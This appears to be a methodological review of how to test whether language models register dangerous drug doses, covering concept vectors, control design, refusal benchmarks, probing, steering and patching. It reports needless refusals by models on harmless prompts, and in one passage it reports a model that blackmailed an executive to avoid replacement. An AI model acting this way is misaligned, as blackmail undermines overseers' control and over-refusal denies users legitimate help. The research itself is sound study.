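Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran a dose test with a harmless control. Their main project applied the story method to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. They paired each concept with an opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. To get a concept's vector, they subtracted the average for the opposite's stories instead of the average of all the emotions, as in the original method.

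The dose test used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and four series of prompts:

| Quantity | Amounts | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 9 values, 1,000 to 9,000 mg | cheerful user, pain gone, wants more |
| Cough syrup | 9 values, 100 to 900 ml | the same |
| Ibuprofen | 14 uneven values, 100 to 19,200 mg | user took it for back pain |
| Steps | 9 values, 1,000 to 9,000 | cheerful user, pain gone, wants to do more |

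The researchers measured the cosine between each vector and the activation at the last token before the reply, in one layer per model. They plotted two vectors and one random direction for each model. In all three models, the cosines for the two vectors rose with the amount of each drug. For steps they stayed near zero, and so did the cosine for the random direction. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the Tylenol result and extended it to two more substances and three model families.

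The step series matches the Tylenol series well because it uses the same numbers and nearly the same wording. The original experiments had no such control. It matches the other drugs less well. The ibuprofen message has different wording, and its numbers grow from three digits to five. The cough syrup numbers have three digits, and even 100 ml is several times a usual dose, so that series contains no safe amount and can't show whether a model responds when the dose crosses the safe limit. Each quantity also appears in only one template.

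A bigger problem is how the researchers chose which vectors to plot. For each of the 1,036 vectors, they measured the change in cosine from the lowest amount to the highest and computed

score = (Tylenol change + ibuprofen change + cough syrup change) / 3 − step change

The researchers then plotted the two highest-scoring vectors in each model, where the score is the interaction formula averaged over three drugs. The plotted vectors therefore show a gap between the drug curves and the step curve partly because they were chosen for having one.

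Three invented vectors show what the rule does:

| Vector | Average drug change | Step change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.09 | +0.08 | 0.01 |
| B | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| C | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

A has the strongest drug response but follows steps almost as closely, so it would never be plotted. The charts would look the same if hundreds of the 1,036 vectors behaved like A. C barely responds to drugs but gets the highest score because its step curve falls. The rule therefore doesn't force the step curves to be flat, and it would have given falling ones higher scores. It does screen out vectors that rise with both drugs and steps, which is the behavior the control was supposed to detect.

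Some of the result survives. Let s be the shift in a model's activation between the lowest and highest amounts. A vector v then changes its reading by roughly v · s, so its score is roughly

v · (average drug shift − step shift)

If the models treated all growing numbers alike, the two shifts would be equal and every vector would score about zero. The large gaps are therefore evidence that drug amounts and step counts affect these models differently. But that difference could reflect medicine versus exercise, or the different ranges of numbers, rather than danger. Among 1,036 vectors, a few are likely to line up with almost any difference, and the rule selects them whatever they represent.

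The random direction is a weak control. Activations in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/64 with any given shift and will look flat almost regardless of what the model does. It is also a single direction, while the two it is compared with are the best of 1,036.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would call for a tougher comparison.

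That 2025 paper is named after a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and, without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights. Among the many directions tested in the model's activations, some passed the usual significance test for correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. The paper argues that researchers should run the whole analysis on a case where the effect can't exist. Here, that could mean replacing the three drugs with three harmless quantities, such as pages read, photos taken and meters cycled, and picking the top two vectors by the same rule. If their gaps were as large as the drug gaps, the drug result would mean little.

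Makin and Orban de Xivry call the underlying mistake circular analysis and note that it can create an interaction out of pure noise. Their remedy is to select on one set of data and test on another. The three drugs make this easy:

1. Choose the top two vectors using only Tylenol and cough syrup, with steps as the control.
2. Fix those vectors, the layer and the token before looking at any other results.
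3. Measure the interaction for ibuprofen against new controls.

The test needs new controls because the rule favors vectors whose step curve is low by chance. Reusing that curve would bias the test, as it would for vector C. One suitable control is "I just cycled {X} meters for my back pain", with the same 14 numbers as the ibuprofen series. Another is ibuprofen in micrograms, where even 19,200 is less than a tenth of one 200 mg tablet. If the vectors rise for milligrams but not for micrograms, a general response to larger amounts of medicine can't explain the difference.

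If the original gap was due to chance, the new interaction is as likely to be negative as positive. If the gap was real, the new interaction will probably be smaller, since selection tends to pick vectors whose first result was exaggerated. Running the test in 20 templates would show whether the remaining gap is reliable. The experimenter can also hold out each drug in turn, though the three results would share data, so they wouldn't be independent confirmations.

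Another option is to choose the vector in advance, which avoids selecting it by its results. The collection includes one that runs from calm to fear. If the value along that vector moved toward fear as the ibuprofen dose rose but stayed level in the microgram and cycling controls, the result would be more convincing than one from the best two of 1,036 vectors.

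## Measuring the effect in the model's answers

A crossed design works with any readout. The model's answer is the easiest to get, because it requires no access to activations, and it is also what a user who has taken too much Tylenol would act on. But the answer is text, so the experimenter has to turn it into a number before comparing doses.

### Four ways to score an answer

A forced choice makes the model pick from a fixed list, such as "safe" or "unsafe". This is easy to score, but it misses any change that doesn't alter the answer. A model that slightly favors "unsafe" at 5,000 mg and strongly favors it at 8,000 mg gives the same answer both times. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and ran every case ten times. Eleven of the models each gave the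 same answer in all ten runs on at least half of the cases. When answers are this consistent, only a large shift in a model's preference would show.

A fixed list of answers can also leave out the best one, which may be to ask about earlier doses. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, ten models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses. But the dilemmas were written to leave no obvious third option, so models may respond differently to a message with missing information.

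Token probabilities are more sensitive than the chosen answer: the probability of "unsafe" as the next word can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while the choice stays the same. But they capture only the immediate answer, before any written reasoning, and a high probability doesn't mean the answer is right. Kousar and colleagues measured the probability that five open models gave to their chosen answer on dosing questions. It averaged 0.86 to 0.96 when the model was right and 0.81 to 0.95 when it was wrong.

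A refusal or warning rate is the share of free-text replies that refuse or warn, and it depends heavily on who or what counts them. A classifier that looks for harmful text will miss a needless refusal, because the refusal itself contains no harmful text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that such a classifier usually found fewer needless refusals in fine-tuned models than a simple search for stock refusal phrases. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier counted replies as engaging with a harmful request when they had directed the user to support services. Directing the user to help is the right reply to an overdose message, so a dose test should count urgent advice to get medical help, not refusals. Unless the experimenter defines mild and urgent warnings separately, the rate counts them the same way.

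To record such differences, a person or a second model can rate the urgency of each reply, for example from 1 to 10. The rating also reflects the judge's habits. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), three model judges ranked 20 systems almost identically, but one judge's scores were 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and the other two were 0.032 and 0.045 below it. A judge's general leniency cancels out if the same judge rates the replies to both doses. The ratings could still be affected by the judge's reaction to the number 8000, so the experimenter should hide the prompt from the judge and mask any dose that the reply repeats.

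### Repeating prompts to measure chance changes

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model warns 90% of the time at both doses. If the experimenter collects one answer per dose, only one of the two will contain a warning in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, even though the dose has no effect. For a model that warns with probability p, the figure is 2p(1 − p), which reaches 50% when p is 0.5.

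Sampling each prompt several times makes it possible to compare how often the model gives each answer. Running the unchanged prompt again as a separate batch gives a retest baseline, which shows how much the answers vary by chance. Turning off the randomness is a poor substitute for repeated sampling, because a single fixed answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give the other answer.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong, so consistency doesn't show whether its answers are correct. Kousar and colleagues collected five answers per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of their eight models, and 93.6% of its answers matched its most common answer to the same question. That most common answer was correct for only 54.8% of questions.

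### Scoring both messages in a pair together

Consider a balanced set in which every safe Tylenol message has a dangerous partner. A program that ignores the dose can still get half of the individual messages right, but it does much worse if it has to get both messages in a pair right:

| Program | Messages right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Warns at every mention of Tylenol | 50% | 0% |
| Never warns | 50% | 0% |
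| Warns at random 90% of the time | 50% | 9% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Responds correctly to the dose | 100% | 100% |

If a program warns with probability p regardless of the dose, it is right with probability p on the dangerous message and 1 − p on the safe one. These average 1/2 for any p, so a score of 50% on single messages is not evidence that its answers depend on the dose. The probability of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so a pair score reliably above 25% is evidence that the answers depend on the dose.

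Accuracy on single messages only loosely determines the pair score. A model that gets 80% of messages right will get 60% of pairs right if each error is in a different pair, but 80% if the errors always occur in both messages of a pair.

Researchers who study refusals use a similar correction. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 sets of protein-design tasks. Each set had a harmless version, a borderline version and a dual-use version, meaning one with a legitimate purpose that someone could also misuse. Overall refusal rates ran from below 1% to about 95%, but a high rate could simply mean that a model refused harmless work too. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated Youden's J:

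J = refusal rate on dual-use tasks − refusal rate on harmless tasks

For matched tasks, J equals the share of pairs the model gets right minus the share it gets backwards. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses at random. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. These tasks are not minimal pairs. In the published example, the phrasing of the request and the software it names change along with the protein.

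Measuring only one kind of error is not enough. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. On one test collection, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and produced harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts but produced harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones.

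### Dosing questions from DoseBench

Kousar and colleagues' DoseBench contains 230 dosing questions. They drew 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing medical collections and wrote 8 themselves. The questions vary in the amount taken, the strength of the tablets, the time since the last dose, the total over 24 hours and the other medicines involved. The correct answer is "yes" for 74, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42.

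The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. Answering "no" to every question would score 49.6%, so these figures alone give little reason to think the models were using the doses. A more informative measure is how much more often a model approved permitted doses than prohibited ones. The last column below gives this difference in percentage points, calculated from the published rates. It is zero for any model whose approvals don't depend on whether the dose is permitted.

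| Model | Accuracy | Permitted doses approved | Prohibited doses approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 21.6% | 14.0% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 60.8% | 24.6% | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 89.2% | 60.5% | 28.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 87.8% | 48.2% | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 77.0% | 22.8% | 54.2 |
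| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 51.4% | 14.9% | 36.5 |

Qwen2.5-14B approved almost no doses, permitted or prohibited, so it ranks as the safest model on approvals of prohibited doses alone, but its approvals were the least related to the rules. GPT-4o-mini approved nearly half of the prohibited doses, yet it distinguished them from permitted ones better than all but one of the other models.

Questions with missing information were the hardest category, with an average accuracy of 43.4%. When the researchers added a reminder to check the strength, timing and total, and to check for missing details, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, most likely because it called so many answerable questions ambiguous. Both newer GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so their scores don't measure how well they perform with it on.

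DoseBench questions differ in more than the dose, so they are not minimal pairs. One question asks whether 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol is safe in one dose, and the correct answer is yes. Another asks about 1,500 mg of paracetamol, and the correct answer is no. But the first also gives the user's age and sex and mentions hair removal, and the two use different names for the drug. If a model answers them differently, any of these differences could be the cause. An experimenter could make a minimal pair by asking one of the questions twice and changing only the amount, from 1,000 to 1,500 mg.

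### Changing the meaning and the wording in one study

A high pair score still needs an invariance test beside it, because some models change their answers after almost any edit. Chandak and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their 50 dilemmas. They had GPT-5.2 separate each case into neutral background and phrases that bear on a value, such as the patient's wishes. They then tested three kinds of prompt:

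- Paraphrases. GPT-5.2 wrote ten paraphrases of each phrase at five intensities, from about 20% to 100% of the words changed.
- Reversals. The phrase took on the opposite meaning, so that a patient who preferred one treatment now preferred the other.
- Retests. The original case was unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times. For each model and case, the researchers found the majority answer in the retest and measured how often the model gave a different one. Averaged over the three models, this flip rate was 3% for the retest, below 9% at every paraphrase intensity and 23% for the reversals.

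The models therefore responded more to meaning than to wording. Flips became slightly more common as more words changed, but paraphrase intensity explained less than 0.3% of the variation. The retest rate is slightly too low as a baseline because the majority answer comes from the same ten runs. If a model is equally likely to give either answer, those runs might split 6 to 4 and give a flip rate of 40%, whereas a new batch would average 50%. The rates are averages over three models, so they could hide one that is much more sensitive to wording than the others.

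The 23% is harder to interpret. More than three quarters of the answers stayed the same after a value was reversed, but a doctor who puts the patient's medical interest first might also give the same advice whatever the patient prefers. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so we can't say how many answers should have changed. In a dose test, the label limits and the expert filter on the templates determine in advance how many should change.

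A dose test can combine both checks by using two wordings of each message at two doses. A model passes a set of four if it warns in both wordings at 8000 mg and in neither at 1000 mg. A program that ignores the dose and warns at random with probability p on each message passes with probability p²(1 − p)², which is at most 1/16. The safe dose needs a second wording too, because a model that always warns would pass an invariance test that used only the dangerous dose.

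### Refusals triggered by alarming words

The best-known case of keyword matching in chatbots is refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as one about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ slightly from safe ones. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with killing a person.

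Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. In a typical partial refusal, it objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed an alarming word in a safe setting such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

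The unsafe prompts were just as important, because the safe prompts alone would have made Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model look excellent. It fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best overall, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Newer models refuse prompts of this kind much less often. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested 340 safe prompts in the style of XSTest and found refusal rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.4% for Llama 3.3. Across the four models in that study, refusals were concentrated in a few types of prompt, including safe settings and role play. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

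But low average refusal rates don't show that the remaining refusals depend on meaning. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested this on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including five from the Qwen3.5 family. They took harmless prompts that each model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same, and the models answered each version ten times. The replacement lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a word that the researchers expected to have no effect changed them by at most 2.

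This is clear evidence that individual words still drive some refusals in open models. It doesn't show how common such refusals are, because the researchers started with prompts the models refused and chose the words most likely to matter. In another test, they added a highly charged word to the end of harmless prompts, and one model's refusal rate rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. This is weaker evidence of keyword matching, because in nearly all of the refusals the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to a change in meaning.

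A refusal from a leading commercial model may come from a separate filter rather than the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, and concluded that the refusals probably reflected Anthropic's service rather than the models' case-by-case reasoning. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Refusal rates this high suggest that refusals depend on the topic rather than on the danger of each question, though a company may choose such a broad rule deliberately.

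The order of the options can also change the results. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models choices between a gamble and a sure outcome. In a task about the model's own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. This is a failed invariance test, because the meaning was the same in both orders. However, the refusals came from a safety filter that doesn't report why it was triggered, and the study couldn't establish the cause.

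Refusals like these can distort a dose test. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 conversations, but these were concentrated among questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. If a filter blocks drug messages at every dose, the curve will be flat even if the model behind it distinguishes the doses. The experimenter should therefore record blocked replies separately from warnings the model writes.

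### Reading a rating from token probabilities

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes combining graded ratings with token probabilities. The prompt requests a rating on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, and ends just before the number. The experimenter then reads the probability the model gives each possible rating, instead of having it generate one.

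Katz converts each probability to surprisal, which is its negative logarithm:

surprisal(r) = −log P(r)

The less likely a rating is, the higher its surprisal. Plotting surprisal against the ratings gives a curve whose lowest point is the model's preferred rating. The spread of the probabilities gives a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H = −[P(1) log P(1) + … + P(5) log P(5)]

Entropy is zero if one rating has all the probability and highest if all five are equally likely. Katz rescales the ratings' probabilities to add up to 1 before calculating entropy.

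In a dose test, the prompt could ask how urgently the user needs medical help. These probabilities are invented:

| Dose (mg) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest rating | Mean rating | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.98 | 1.92 |
| 7,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.74 | 0.92 |

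The most likely rating is the same at 5,000 and 7,000 mg, so a forced choice would show no difference. But at 7,000 mg the model's probabilities are more concentrated and its mean rating is higher.

Katz tested the method on four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, partly using words with two meanings. The 14-billion-parameter models rated "bug" on scales from 1 to 9, as highly ecological in a sentence about a garden insect and as highly technological in one about software. The 3-billion-parameter model preferred a rating of 1 on every scale for both meanings. Over 90 items, ratings differed from the expected ones by an average of 2.95 points for the smallest model and about 1.4 for the largest. However, only one researcher had set the expected ratings.

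These results show that the method can detect a change in meaning when the key word stays the same, but not that it works for doses or for larger models. The rescaling can also mislead, because it ignores every reply that doesn't begin with a rating. If a model gives the five digits a combined probability of only 2% and would almost always begin with a warning, the rescaled ratings describe a reply it would rarely give. The experimenter should report the combined probability alongside the curve.

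Dose tests have another problem, because both the doses and the ratings are numbers. A model that tended to copy the first digit of the dose would rate 1000 mg as 1, 3000 mg as 3 and 5000 mg as 5, so its ratings would rise with the dose even if it had no grasp of danger. Repeating the test with the scale reversed, so that 1 means an emergency, would expose this. A model that responded to the danger should then prefer lower ratings as the dose rises, but one that copied digits would still give higher ratings.

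## Measuring the effect inside the model and checking that it is used

A model's activations will nearly always differ between a 1,000 mg message and an 8,000 mg message, because the messages contain different tokens. A difference just before the reply can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Presence. The activation contains a trace of the changed token. This could be nothing more than a copy of the digit 8.
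- Computation. The activation contains something the model has worked out from several tokens, such as that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is too much.
- Use. The model relies on that result when it writes the reply, so altering the result would alter the advice.

An "afraid" reading that rises with the dose shows that the model contains some information about the dose. Controls such as the step count help to show that the model has computed something from that information. Neither shows that the model uses the result when it writes its advice, because it could represent the danger at one token and base the advice on information stored at another.

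### Traces of a copied digit

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) showed how easily a single token leaves a trace at the end of a prompt. The study built 137 families of prompts from 77 arithmetic word problems. Each family contained ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number. The study tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Ouro, which runs its layers up to four times before it answers.

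Shalev Merin then tested two kinds of probe, which predicted the digit from the activation at the last prompt token, on questions not used in training. The ordinary probe, which received one activation at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The minimal-pair probe received the same activations minus the average of the ten copies. It was right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the models, and 92% to 97% in the smaller Ouro model.

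The subtraction helps because it removes everything the ten copies share, including the story, the names and the other numbers. The differences that remain are small. In the smaller Ouro model, the spread among the ten copies was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. An ordinary probe has to detect these small differences among the much larger ones between questions. Training it on about 45,000 questions raised its accuracy to 31% in the larger Ouro model and at most 52% in the larger Qwen model, still well below the minimal-pair probe's accuracy, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

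A probe can also succeed on information that has little effect on the answer. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park and varied either their number or their color. In the smaller Ouro model, the minimal-pair probe identified the digit 96% to 100% of the time and the color word 99% to 100%, yet changing the number changed the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of families. Activations at the last token would probably differ between two dose prompts in the same way, even in a model with no medical knowledge.

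### Five questions about a computed value

Copies also make it hard to show that a model has computed something. If an activation contains copies of two digits, a probe trained to find their sum may do better than chance by reading the copies. Shalev Merin's protocol therefore asks five questions about a suspected value, such as the sum of two numbers in a word problem:

1. Does the activation contain more than copies? A linear probe trained on separate copies of the two digits can reach only a certain accuracy, called the copy ceiling. Accuracy above this ceiling shows that the model has combined the digits.
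2. Does the value follow the operation? A model can blend two numbers in a way that makes both their sum and their difference readable. The experimenter changes "gave her 13 more stickers" to "took 13 of her stickers" and checks whether the activation now favors the difference.
3. Is the effect larger than blending alone would produce? Shalev Merin generated 420 artificial sets of activations containing copies and random blends but no computed sum. The pass mark was 1.5 times the highest score among them, rounded up.
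4. Does the value stand out from other combinations of the inputs? This comparison is only descriptive, with no pass mark.
5. Does the model use it? The experimenter replaces the part of the activation that represents the value with the same part from a partner prompt, and checks whether the output becomes the partner's.

The last test needs three safeguards. Replacing the whole activation shows whether anything at that place affects the output, and replacing a random part of the same size shows how much any disturbance changes it. The experimenter also has to exclude the copied digits from the replaced part, because they can change the output by themselves. In one arithmetic task, replacing the part that represented an intermediate result changed the number the model later wrote in 30% of pairs. This fell to 2% when the copied digit was excluded.

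Shalev Merin also tried the tests on cases with a known answer, and the original version of the second test failed. It compared probe accuracies, and it missed a sum that the model was about to write. Probes at that point could read even random functions of the two digits 99% to 100% of the time, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the sum. A replacement, which compares how much of the variation in the activations each value explains, passed two new checks. But in small models trained for the purpose, it also gave a positive result at tokens where the value was present and the model didn't use it, so passing the second test is not evidence that the model uses the value.

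A crossed design can test whether the model combines the amount with the substance. If the activation contained only a copy of the amount added to a copy of the substance, the interaction between Tylenol and steps would be zero for every concept vector. An interaction reliably different from zero therefore shows that the model has combined the two, but not that the combination represents danger.

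A new pair of prompts about an invented drug can test the second question. In one version, adults must not take more than 4000 mg a day; in the other, they must not take less. A user who took 7000 mg is in danger only in the first version, and a user who took 1000 mg only in the second. If the "afraid" reading tracks the danger, it should rise with the dose in the first version and fall in the second. If it is only a fixed combination of the dose and the limit, it should change with the dose in the same way in both versions.

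### A country the model represents but doesn't use

The clearest case of a model holding information without using it is a question with a hidden step. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires the model to identify the country without writing its name. From layer 12 of 28 onward, a simple readout at the last prompt token identified the country 92% to 100% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing among the 25 countries used. This accuracy does not show that the model used the country information at that token to look up the capital.

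Shalev Merin tested this on 1,038 cities by replacing activations with those from a prompt about a city in another country. At the last token of the city's name, replacing the whole activation changed the answer to the other country's capital in 85% of pairs, and replacing only the part that represents the country did so in 79%. At the last token of the prompt, neither replacement changed any answers.

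Those replacements were in layers 8, 12 and 16. In a pilot, replacing the whole activation at the last token changed at most 5% of answers through layer 20, but changed all of them at layer 24, by which point the model had already found the capital. The last token did carry a trace of the country in earlier layers, but the model used the country information at the city's token instead.

Dose experiments usually measure at a similar place, the last token before the reply, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In a 28-layer model that would be around layer 19, where the trace of the country had no effect. A strong "afraid" reading there in Claude isn't evidence that the representation being measured affects Claude's medical advice. It may well do so, since Claude is a different model and medical advice is a different kind of output.

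### Could a copied digit raise the "afraid" reading?

Part of the difference between the 1,000 and 8,000 mg prompts at the colon is probably a copy of the changed digit. Suppose the digits 1 and 8 leave traces c₁ and c₈. Copying then changes the projection onto the "afraid" vector v by

(c₈ − c₁) · v / |v|

This matters only if the difference between the traces points partly along v. There is good reason to expect little overlap, because Sofroniew and colleagues built the vector from stories and never fitted it to the dose prompts. A probe trained to separate 1,000 mg prompts from 8,000 mg prompts could succeed by detecting the digit, but the "afraid" vector had no such training, so any overlap with the digit's trace would need another cause.

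The trace is also a poor explanation for a smooth dose-response curve because it mostly seems to record which digit was there, not how large it was. When Shalev Merin's probe was wrong, it missed the true digit by 3.8 on average, about the same as random guesses (3.7). A trace like this could raise the "afraid" reading at 3000, lower it at 5000 and raise it again at 7000, so it would seldom put four doses in rising order.

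But the trace was partly ordered, since a linear fit explained 57% of the variation in the digit's value. Copying could therefore add some slope. Copying is harder to rule out in the cheerful-overdose experiment, which had only two doses.

The experimenter can measure the overlap with three comparisons.

The "afraid" reading should move farther between the two doses than readings along nearly all of several hundred random directions. This test is easy to pass because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shalev Merin found that the variation between questions along the digit's directions was 6.5 to 24 times the average. A concept vector is a difference between averages of activations on real text, so it probably also lies mostly along these high-variance directions, where it could overlap with the digit more than a random direction would. A better comparison is to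 shuffle the emotion labels among the stories and build vectors from the shuffled groups. These vectors don't represent any emotion, but they tend to lie along the same high-variance directions.

To test whether the movement is specific to fear, the experimenter could use the same procedure to build vectors for unrelated concepts, using stories about rain, gardening or train travel. If "rain" rises with the Tylenol dose as much as "afraid" does, the curve is weak evidence about fear. Other emotions are less suitable for this test because an overdose may plausibly raise or lower them too.

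A harmless number series, such as the step-count control, tests the effect of the digit directly. This works because a copied digit leaves a similar trace in different contexts. In the smaller Ouro model, a probe trained on numbers needed for the problem could read numbers in the irrelevant sentence 78% to 97% of the time. The 8 in "8000 steps" should therefore move the "afraid" reading by about as much as the 8 in "8000 mg", leaving the interaction mostly free of copying. This is the most useful of the three comparisons because it also controls for a general response to large numbers.

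### What steering and patching have shown so far

A reading that passes all these comparisons could still be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's output. To test this, the experimenter has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. Steering adds a concept vector at a strength the experimenter chooses. Patching copies in all or part of an activation from another prompt, so the size of the change comes from the model's own activations.

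Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering strongly affected other kinds of behavior. Steering with "blissful" raised the model's preference for the steered activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and had a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. It did so in 22% of trials without steering and 72% when steered toward "desperate".

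These experiments show that emotion vectors can influence what Claude does, but they don't show that Claude uses the "afraid" vector when it answers a question about Tylenol. A vector can affect Claude's choice between two activities without affecting its medical advice.

Steering also shows what a vector can do when researchers amplify it, which may be more than it does in an ordinary conversation. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. In the dose templates, the cosines ranged from about −0.08 to 0.08, so the natural change along any of the plotted vectors was at most about 0.16 of the activation's length, less than a third of the change added by steering. This is less of a concern for the blackmail result, which needed a strength of only 0.05, though the researchers applied the steering throughout the scenario.

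One of their examples is closer to a reply about a dose. A user says that their paintings predict disasters, and Claude politely suggests coincidence. When the researchers steered it strongly away from "calm", it told the user to get to a psychiatrist immediately. So at least one of these vectors can change how urgently Claude recommends medical care, though this is a single conversation and doesn't involve a dose.

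On Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering on preferences was unstable. All 10 vectors tested in a smaller preliminary round worked as expected, but in the full replication the effects were mostly reversed. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* attributes the reversal to the model's safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the safety training was the same in both rounds. The number of emotions and stories changed between rounds, and the direction of the effect may depend on such details.

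Steering experiments also need random directions for comparison. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used 50 of them with two small Qwen2.5 models. They built eight emotion vectors from labeled online comments and combined them into one that runs from negative to positive emotion. Steering with this vector changed the models' judgments of whether a tweet was positive or negative, but less than the strongest random direction did. Only a version cleaned with neutral text did better than all 50 random directions.

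The same study shows that a classifier can read information accurately from a model's activations even when removing the directions it reads has little effect on the model's answers. Classifiers that received only the eight emotion readings judged the tweets correctly 89% and 91% of the time. When Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions from the activations, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they made an equally large change by removing random directions. On film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points, too small to be reliable. The models may have had the same information in other directions, so these figures don't prove that the models ignored the emotion directions.

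Removing a direction can also change the model's output on unrelated text. *Centered Ablation* (2026) removed an "afraid" direction from the last layer of Gemma 2 9B. This changed the model's preferred next token at 16.4% of the sampled points in frightened stories, but also at 11.6% in happy, sad and angry ones. A refined method reduced these figures to 5.1% and 3.0%. If removing "afraid" makes an overdose reply less urgent, the experimenter should therefore check that it doesn't change replies about recipes or train times just as much.

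The interpretation of Keeman's patching experiment depends on how success is defined. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into the processing of vignettes without them. The patch succeeded in at most 87.5% of pairs whose texts expressed the same emotion, and in all pairs whose texts expressed different emotions. Keeman concludes that the patch carried a general signal that the text was emotional, which helped the model identify the vignette's own emotion. But the paper also describes success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text into a grief vignette transferred rage specifically, which contradicts the conclusion. There were also only 8 same-emotion pairs and 17 different-emotion pairs, so a single failed pair accounts for the gap between 87.5% and 100%.

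### Moving the "afraid" component between doses

The decisive experiment would patch the dose prompts themselves. The experimenter runs the same message with 1000 mg and with 8000 mg and saves the activations at the colon, h₁ and h₈. Let u be the "afraid" vector scaled to length 1. While the model processes the 1000 mg message, the experimenter replaces h₁ in one of three ways:

whole activation: h₁ → h₈

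"afraid" component only: h₁ → h₁ + [(h₈ − h₁) · u] u

everything else: h₁ → h₈ − [(h₈ − h₁) · u] u

The model then writes its reply, and the experimenter records whether it urges the user to get medical help. A fourth condition makes a change of the same size as the "afraid" component in a random direction. The possible results have different explanations:

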